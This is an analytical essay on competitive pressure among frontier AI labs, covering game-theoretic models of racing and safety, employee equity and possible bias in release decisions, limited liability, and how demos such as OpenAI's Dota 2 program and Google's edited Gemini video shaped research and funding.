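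One argument for faster progress, suggested in 80,000 Hours' guide, is that if labs held back now, the world's stock of computer chips could keep growing, and AI might then advance much more suddenly when work resumed. Ellen replied that manufacturers make so many chips largely because the labs order them. That is a good answer if all the labs slow down, but if only one does, its rivals will probably buy the chips.

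### Is one's own lab safer?

The founders of several labs have thought that theirs would be the safest. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The two men founded OpenAI a few months later, and the email came out years afterward in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic's founders broke away from OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI after he also fell out with OpenAI. Each new company offered an alternative to an earlier one and gave it another competitor. At most one of these labs can be the safest, so most of the founders who thought theirs would be must have been wrong.

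Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. The company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's idea that good practice spreads, though the other two companies might have written their frameworks anyway. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research and with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but regards its decision to drop its promise to pause as a concession to competitive pressure.

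In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. "Better us than them" only compares developers with each other, so it can be true of a lab that is running a risk nobody should accept.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the other premises. Suppose that without our lab, there is a 25% chance that whoever builds AGI first will cause a disaster. Our lab would have a 15% chance of causing one if it built AGI first, and it has a 30% chance of finishing first if it enters the race. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 22%. But if the extra competition makes the other labs hurry and their risk rises to 30%, the overall risk becomes 25.5%. That is slightly higher than if our lab had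 stayed out, even though our lab is twice as safe as its rivals.

### Does a lead get spent on safety?

A lab that is six months ahead could use that time for testing and still finish first. But the lead also attracts customers, talented staff and politicians' attention, which are the reasons for thinking a careful lab should lead. Using up the lead on testing puts these benefits at risk, so a lab that values its influence will be tempted to save the lead for a more important occasion.

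Zarkesh saw something like this at Anthropic. Decisions that might have caused the company to fall behind seemed to need a very strong justification. Anthropic's strategy also changed. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

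Still, Anthropic has given up some of its lead. Zarkesh praises it for delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these steps reduced its lead.

Governments may face the same temptation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Someone could think this way without being reckless if they believed that losing the race would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

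### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this kind of reasoning into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

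A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

In a model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. If the follower concedes, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

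The follower can also undercut the leader. To make up the gap, it must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. Its own safety is then just under s − Δ, and so is its expected payoff, because it values its own success at 1. Undercutting therefore pays whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The most safety the leader can keep without giving the follower a reason to undercut is

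s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of Δ = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The leader can't simply choose to be safer. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader tries s = 0.6. The follower would get 0.3 by conceding and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it undercuts and wins with a safety level just below 0.4. The world is then no safer than if the leader had chosen 0.4 itself.

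Both teams want to avoid a disaster, and neither is greedier or more careless than the other. The leader uses its lead to improve safety, as supporters of "better us than them" hope, but when enmity between the teams is high, the lead improves safety very little.

Enmity here means how much a team would dislike its rival succeeding safely. A lab might dislike that outcome because it would lose money or because it expects the rival to misuse its power. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, which could make losing less bad for a lab.

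"Better us than them" usually also includes a second kind of distrust, the belief that the rival is less careful than it appears. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this, but a small change to their model can. If the follower thinks the leader's precautions work only half as well as they really do, it values conceding half as much, at 0.5s(1 − e), while its payoff from undercutting stays the same. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.2, the leader's maximum safety then falls from 1 to one third. The follower's suspicion alone creates a two-thirds chance of disaster, even though the follower feels little hostility and may be quite wrong about the leader.

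Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. If µ is less than e and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ = 0.5 and e = 1, this is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The risk rises because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when there are more teams. A well-meaning new lab therefore usually makes the race more dangerous in this model, which treats all teams as equally well-meaning.

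Knowing how capable the teams are can also increase the risk. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk for the same two teams is 75%, because nobody can tell when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues found that this ignorance was always the safest condition. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so labs that hid their progress to reduce the danger might find it harder to reach an agreement.

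### What the model leaves out

The 80% in the table comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast. In the model, one team wins a single race with a definite end, and the result is either complete success or disaster. Real AI systems can cause smaller accidents along the way, which might frighten customers and governments into demanding more care, or might teach a lab that it can survive an accident. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged other simplifications, such as assuming the same enmity between every pair of teams and leaving out uncertainty about how safe each team is.

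The model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed. Some precautions improve the product, as human feedback did for chatbots, so competition encourages labs to take them. Labs are more likely to neglect precautions against dangers that customers don't notice, or that mostly affect other people.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, lawsuits and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, thought these pressures were weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many victims of an accident would not be customers, and the damage could be more than any company could pay for.

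They also questioned whether being first is worth so much, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI development has no finish line, companies compete to stay ahead rather than to win permanently. They still have a reason to hurry when the gap is small, but they have more reason to cooperate because they will face the same rivals again.

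Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little if a rival breaks its word, and gain little by breaking their own. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so companies could meet that standard while still competing on everything else.

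Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and the one with the better performance (capability minus safety) is more likely to win but not certain to. The more decisive the race, measured by a number m, the more a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when m = 1 and about 88% when m = 10.

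More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raised the chance of winning by more. When each side learned the other's capability, some races became safer because the sides found they were far apart, and others became more dangerous because they found they were close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when luck mattered so little that a small lead nearly decided the race.

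If a lab believes recursive self-improvement will soon turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, it will treat the race as highly decisive and accept more risk to stay ahead. It has less reason to take that risk if it expects rivals to keep overtaking each other.

In the original model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), when competitors were moderately hostile, the one behind used a risky technology only if it caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing an earlier version of that work, report that a larger gap increased the risk when hostility was high. The follower may gamble because it has no other way to win. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states a similar result. If real labs behave this way, a careful lab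 that pulls far ahead could provoke its rivals into taking more risks.

In one later model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of a catastrophe doesn't slow the racers down. The catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. A player who also believes that its rival would be more careless has a further reason to go first, because waiting then seems more dangerous.

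*Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that greater danger can prolong a race if the risk continues after firms stop developing the technology. Firms that already face a high risk have little future left to protect, so they lose little by adding more risk. If stopping removes the risk, greater danger shortens the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. In this model, higher risk, faster safety research and more patience about profits all make it easier for the firms to hold each other to a safe pace. Under some conditions, though, they race forever even when safety research advances almost as fast as they do.

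Greater danger has different effects in the two models, mainly because slowing down removes the danger in only one of them. Researchers who think a catastrophe is likely whatever they do are in a similar position to the firms with little left to protect, so believing that AGI is inevitable can make frightened people less careful.

### Zarkesh's letter

In all these models, the players' distrust of each other is fixed from the start. Zarkesh argues that at Anthropic, the race itself helps sustain distrust.

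Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh left about three months before publishing the letter, which is dated 26 November 2026 and was updated on 1 December. One reason for leaving was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

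Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and the letter doesn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy. Zarkesh thinks the problem starts with that altruism. If people believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they see keeping it ahead as altruistic, and they can more easily justify weakening a safety policy to do so.

Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, which also gives it a reason to think badly of its competitors. If it came to trust Altman and OpenAI more, its speed would be harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks individual employees feel the same pressure, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh did not notice the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

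In the race model's terms, the leader has a reason to keep its estimate of e high, and a high e makes it unsafe for anyone to slow down. Each side can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

Zarkesh is only one source, and had already decided to leave Anthropic. Few people do leave, by Zarkesh's own account, and those who stayed might describe the same meetings differently. The company's strategy may also have changed because AI advanced faster than the founders expected. Their low opinion of rivals could be true even though it is convenient. They had worked with Altman, and Zarkesh accepts that their distrust has a history. But a company with so much at stake in that opinion should be especially careful to check it.

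OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and are normally closely guarded, as a possible basis for an agreement to slow down. Zarkesh saw this as an act of good faith, but admitted that the measure might favour OpenAI and was only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh thought Amodei was dismissive in giving the disclosure only one sentence in an essay. Zarkesh also called for Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and urged former colleagues to meet more people outside the company, whose culture Zarkesh had once described as a "hive mind."

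On 4 December Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to OpenAI's proposal by publishing Anthropic's own figures on the same measure and offering to collaborate. This partly met Zarkesh's request. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Zarkesh had predicted that almost any measure would face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic might struggle to tell whether it was raising them for safety or to protect its lead.

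## How much money is at stake, and does it bend judgement?

Zarkesh thought altruism made it painful for Anthropic's staff to doubt the company. Doubting it could also cost them money. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, employees held shares and options worth roughly $232 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026, or about $44 million each on average.

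### What the labs pay

Most of this equity is stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed when the company grants them. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Investors paid $83 a share in the offering, so a typical option was worth about $80. Options can encourage gambling because the holder gains if the share price soars but loses nothing more once it falls below the fixed price. But Anthropic's share price is so far above $2.91 that these options gain and lose value like ordinary shares.

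The average is misleading because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees have more than $10 million and that 600 early ones have more than $100 million. Fore puts the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more. If the estimate Cameron quotes is right, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

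Journalists also disagree about what the whole company is worth. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nolan values the company at about $1.76 trillion at that price, and Cameron at $1.27 trillion. Nolan's figure implies about 18 billion shares and Cameron's about 13 billion, so Cameron's probably leaves out options and some other claims. By 28 November, Nolan reported a value closer to $1 trillion. Some of this apparent fall of about 40% in nine days may come from counting fewer shares, since 13 billion shares would be worth only about $1.08 trillion even at the offer price.

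Most of the staff's wealth is still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Until then, news about Anthropic can raise or lower the value of their shares, and they can do little to protect themselves.

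OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than any other large technology start-up had paid, according to The Wall Street Journal. Staff have so far relied on tender offers to sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The company had approved sales of more than $10 billion, so some holders probably kept their shares because they expected the price to rise.

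In 2025, Anthropic let staff sell up to $2 million of shares each at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. By the time Anthropic listed, its value had risen about 24-fold, although each share rose by less because the company had issued many new ones. Staff who sold early missed the later gain on those shares and may be slower to sell next time.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Until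 the listing, investors' opinion of the company will directly affect when its employees can sell their shares, and for how much.

Google DeepMind and Meta pay their researchers partly in the parent company's shares, and the value of xAI staff's shares now depends on SpaceX. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so one late model would barely change the value of a DeepMind researcher's shares, though a bonus or promotion could still depend on releasing the model on time.

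A few researchers have received much larger offers. Meta set up a superintelligence lab in 2025 and tried to recruit from all its rivals. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though one researcher who moved to Meta called this false. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, then 24, turned down about $125 million over four years before accepting about $250 million. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports packages in the hundreds of millions for the most sought-after researchers, often with favourable vesting terms.

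### How equity could affect a safety decision

Suppose a researcher has found a worrying test result and must recommend releasing a model now or delaying it six months. The value of the researcher's equity depends on what investors expect the company to earn. New models bring in customers, and a delay gives rivals time to win those customers.

Unvested equity also gives researchers a reason not to annoy the managers who can dismiss them. Until 2024, OpenAI could even threaten to take back vested equity from people who left without signing a promise not to criticise the company. Someone with almost all their savings in one company also has an unusual amount to lose by concluding that its main product is dangerous.

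If a delay cut the expected value of a researcher's $5 million in equity by 5%, the researcher would lose $250,000 in expected value. The 5% is invented, but it is a reasonable starting point because pushing all of a company's future profits back by six months would reduce their present value by 4.7%, at a discount rate of 10% a year. One late model usually affects only some of those profits, so the loss would be smaller, but it could be larger if customers left for good.

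The same 5% costs other people much more:

| Holder | Equity | Cost of a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher in the example | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Anthropic employee in the middle (rough estimate) | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee | $44 million | $2.2 million |
| Each Anthropic founder | $19.9 billion | about $1 billion |

At Anthropic, the people with the most say over a release therefore have by far the most money to lose by delaying it.

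An ordinary researcher rarely decides alone whether to delay a release. If their objection raises the chance of a delay by ten percentage points, it costs them $25,000 on average, which is small compared with a salary at one of these labs. Unvested equity may matter more. If half of the $5 million has not vested, and arguing hard for a delay adds a 10% chance of losing the job, the expected loss is another $250,000.

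Equity can also be a reason for caution. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 10% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, and that six months of testing would remove this risk but lower the share price by 5%. The accident risk also costs shareholders 5% on average, so the two options are financially equal for them. If the risk were any higher, even a purely selfish shareholder would want to wait. But equity gives nobody a financial reason to prevent harm that investors never hear about or that costs the company nothing.

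These sums could tempt researchers to compromise their judgement, but they may resist. A researcher who already has millions may also care less about another $250,000 than someone with no savings would.

### Wishful thinking

People with $250,000 at stake are more likely to sincerely come to believe that a serious danger is small than to knowingly hide it, which few would do.

Guy Mayraz tested this kind of bias in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). Participants looked at charts of past wheat prices, predicted a later price and earned a bonus for accuracy. Mayraz randomly made each of them a "farmer", who earned more if the price was high, or a "baker", who earned more if it was low. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, even when the bonus for accuracy was larger. Because the roles were random, the financial stake must have caused the difference. But Kai Barron, in *Belief updating*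 (2021), found no such bias when people revised their estimates after good or bad financial news.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what managers who had worked on mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis did with their own homes. The managers had been no more cautious than lawyers or stock analysts with no special knowledge of housing, so most of them probably believed in the market they were helping to inflate. Their pay may have encouraged that belief, or optimists may have been more likely to take the job.

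Nobody has published a similar study of AI labs, comparing employees' equity with their safety recommendations, so there is no direct evidence that equity has caused a lab to release a model too early. Comparing companies doesn't help much, because they differ in many other ways. For example, Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in 2025, yet critics still accuse OpenAI of rushing.

Anthropic could investigate this with its own records. Its staff become free to sell their equity on known dates, so it could check whether the same people judged similar risks differently before and after selling much of it.

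### Is a catastrophe worse for a company than bankruptcy?

When a company fails, its shareholders lose at most what they invested. They normally don't have to give up their homes or savings to repay its creditors or compensate its victims. Some people conclude that, in purely financial terms, a company has no more reason to fear destroying the world than to fear going bankrupt.

A hypothetical lab worth $1.5 trillion must choose between releasing a model now and waiting. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that its rivals will ruin it. If it releases now, it will beat them, but there is a 10% chance that the model will cause a catastrophe that also destroys the company. On average, waiting leaves the shareholders with $1.2 trillion and releasing leaves them with $1.35 trillion, so they gain $150 billion by releasing. This is true however terrible the catastrophe would be, because the calculation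 leaves out the harm to everyone else. If that harm were included, waiting would be the better choice for any catastrophe that did more than $1.5 trillion of damage to others, which is a little over 1% of what the world produces in a year.

Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Good evidence from other industries supports this. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on preventing pollution.

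Legal liability deters smaller disasters better than larger ones. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose a great deal in court, so as labs become more valuable, they have more reason to avoid harm that costs billions. The severe harms in OpenAI's safety framework start at hundreds of billions of dollars. At that scale, a company may be unable to pay, and victims would first have to prove that its model caused the harm.

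According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told, but it doesn't limit anyone else's right to sue. Executives could also go to prison if convicted of a crime, regardless of what their shares are worth.

Reputation affects a lab much as legal liability does. A lab has good reason to avoid an accident that would drive its customers away. But if an accident would be bad enough to close the company, reputation gives the lab no extra reason to avoid an even worse one.

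Anthropic could easily survive a six-month delay, although the argument also assumes that waiting could ruin the company. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

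A longer pause could be more dangerous for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized revenue from the first half of the year. It can pay only if it keeps growing fast, and Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that its quarterly growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. If its executives believe that, they will see a long pause as a threat to the company's survival.

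Employees and shareholders would suffer in a catastrophe too, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but perhaps not a very strong one. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. By that standard, the researcher in the example should give up $250,000 only if the delay cuts the researcher's own risk of death by about 1.9 percentage points. Reducing everyone's risk by 0.1 points would save about eight million lives on average, but would be worth only $13,000 to the researcher.

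The $13 million figure comes from people's choices about much smaller risks, and someone rich or with children would probably pay more. A person who cared only about their own money and safety could rationally oppose a delay that would save millions of lives, though most people also care about strangers.

### What people give up for their work

Scientists sometimes accept less money for work they value. Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), compared the job offers that biologists received at the end of their postdoctoral research. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered the same person less money. The trade-off appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

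Frontier labs hire mostly from that fortunate group. They offer very high pay along with the best computers and colleagues, so many of their researchers have never had to choose between money and interesting work.

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, 2010) analysed survey data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in industry. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence tended to apply for more patents, as did those who cared more about money. Neither study measured what scientists would give up to protect the public, which is a different matter from what they would give up for interesting work.

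Retention figures suggest that researchers don't simply follow the highest salary. In 2025 SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated that 80% of employees at Anthropic stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, which could afford to pay as well as any of them. People may have stayed at Anthropic because they believed in its mission, but its shares were also rising quickly, and these figures can't show whether people stayed out of conviction or to wait for their shares to vest.

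Refused offers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Amodei said in 2025 that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some wouldn't speak to Zuckerberg. He also refused to break the company's pay scale to match individual offers. His employees could not have known how well Anthropic would do, but staying probably paid many of them better than leaving. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, who had co-founded another AI company, refused a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

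Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with some equity still unvested, which is clearer evidence that a researcher can put other concerns before money.

High pay can also make researchers more independent. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Those researchers are hard to replace, and someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. Their independence depends largely on whether they have been able to sell their equity. A researcher with $5 million in cash can object to a release more freely than one who has to stay two more years to receive the same amount.

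### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Some employees also plan to donate, and the company matches their gifts of equity with its own shares. Others have more ordinary plans, such as buying a family home or supporting relatives (Kanchwala, 2026, *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*).

*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, but he thought the sense of danger around AI might make these donors act faster.

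Even if the founders keep their promise, they will still have a reason to want a high share price, because the charities will get more. This is true even of a founder who plans to give everything away. Sataua valued the pledge at about $79 billion in October, using the last private share price. At the offer price in November, it was worth $112 billion.

For a committed altruist, the pledge could even make a delay harder to accept. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, it would cost the charities $5.6 billion. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, as charity evaluators have estimated for some of the best health programmes, that money could save about 1.1 million people. The true number would be lower, since the cheapest opportunities would run out. But a founder could sincerely believe that delaying a model would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths, and would feel much less guilty about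 opposing the delay than someone who wanted the money for themselves.

A founder can also give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still help decide how the founders' special share votes. The pledge would reduce the financial pressure more if the founders gave their shares to charities that sold them quickly and invested the money elsewhere. The charities would then lose nothing if Anthropic delayed its next model, and the founders would lose much less.

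## How do demos, launches and revenue decide what researchers work on?

OpenAI needed money years before it had anything to sell. It raised some of that money by demonstrating its systems, and this affected what its researchers worked on. A good demo can persuade an investor to pay for more chips, a cloud company to offer a discount or a talented engineer to apply for a job. It has to impress people who will never read the research, and it usually has to be ready by a set date.

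Emails that OpenAI (2024) published while Elon Musk was suing it show that he set it a deadline in February 2016, about two months after its launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that the team could achieve something conventionally significant in that time, but that a field-changing result would be harder, riskier and slower. Researchers facing a deadline like this will tend to choose the conventional project.

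### Dota 2

OpenAI's best-known early demo was a program that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The researchers began with a simpler one-on-one version. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, agreed with Musk to reveal the program around the game's annual world championship. Brockman had planned to announce beforehand that it had beaten the best player, then let visitors try it at a terminal. Musk suggested a match against a star professional instead. On 11 August the program beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin in two straight games (Morris, 2017).

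A month earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that people could still exploit the program by playing weirdly. Visitors to the championship beat it dozens of times this way. A match against one professional, who plays normally, shows how good a system is at its best, but safety depends much more on how it behaves at its worst, when many people are trying strange things.

On the night of the match, Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders spent the following weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for help with the five-player version, which he thought would need about $300 million of computing at list price. Microsoft had already agreed to supply about $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Nadella later testified that Microsoft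 had expected promotional benefits from its early discounts (Quartz, 2026). But its executives calculated that the new deal would lose about $150 million and refused. OpenAI used Google's computers instead, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents.

The match did not win over the company Altman most wanted to impress. Microsoft did invest $1 billion in July 2019, three months after OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions at the full game. OpenAI had also just created a for-profit subsidiary to make fundraising easier, as Fortune (2019) noted. The court documents point to reasons for the investment other than the victory. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, and he and Nadella thought OpenAI's research on language models was promising. Each side in the lawsuit chose which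 documents to publish, so the full record might support a different explanation.

The project had clearer effects inside OpenAI, where it helped convince the founders that they would need billions of dollars for computers. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, an adviser told Musk in April 2018 that the program's rapid improvement was making some employees worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. OpenAI also used Dota to recruit. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Szymon Sidor, who worked on the project, said that most of the work was engineering. Scaling up existing algorithms usually brought faster progress than spending months on exotic ones, so a good engineer was more useful to the team than someone with unusual ideas.

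In December 2018 Altman sent Musk a list of OpenAI's plans. It began with a final Dota tournament and several demos of a robot hand, including one with a Rubik's cube, all due in the next three months. Further down, Altman mentioned that language research was going well and might produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. That research led to ChatGPT, but a lab that judged projects by how well they would demo in early 2019 could easily have neglected it. The games and robots did help make OpenAI famous enough to attract staff and donors while the language research was still at an early stage.

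### GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had opposed the 2019 investment because he wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. According to his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, he challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam without preparing it for the specific questions. He expected this to take two or three years. Within months Brockman gave GPT-4 the test in front of Gates, according to The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*, and the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023.

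The exam was a better test than most demos because a sceptic had chosen the task. It also helped change Gates's mind, and he later compared it to first seeing a graphical user interface in 1980. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, but it had begun negotiating with OpenAI the previous summer, so the exam probably strengthened an existing interest.

OpenAI also used sales as a kind of demo. In 2022, the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to the notes of Mira Murati, then a vice-president. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see this before they could justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. The revenue would be only 1% of the full $10 billion, so it mattered more as evidence that customers would pay than as a source of funds. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies.

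OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview," which suggests an experiment more than a product. Altman later explained that it used existing technology. Two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out about the launch on Twitter. Toner testified that OpenAI's processes for decisions that materially affected its mission were inadequate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and had the effects of a major product launch, although a research preview can be a sensible way to learn how people use a model.

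In mid-January 2023, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, asked Sam Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and said sooner was best. Altman replied in a later message that OpenAI had reached its limit of six million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who had tried to sign up. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February. Google, meanwhile, declared a "code red" because ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business.

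### An edited video and two proofs

In February 2023 an advert for Bard, Google's new chatbot, included a factual mistake about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google took fewer chances when it announced its Gemini model that December. It published a video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. In one scene, it seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. Google had given the model still photographs with written prompts, including a hint that the pictures showed a game, and had added the voices afterwards.

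Google admitted in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and removed delays, but a viewer would have thought the conversation had happened. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, defended the video as a way to inspire developers. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the announcement. Investors had also seen Gemini's strong test scores, so the video was only part of the reason. The episode showed that a lab could get public attention for an ability its model did not yet have in the form shown.

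A mathematical proof is harder for a lab to fake. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed a prize of this sort by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem in which a computer must find out whether a set of simple conditions can all be true together. According to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October. A computer had checked the proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

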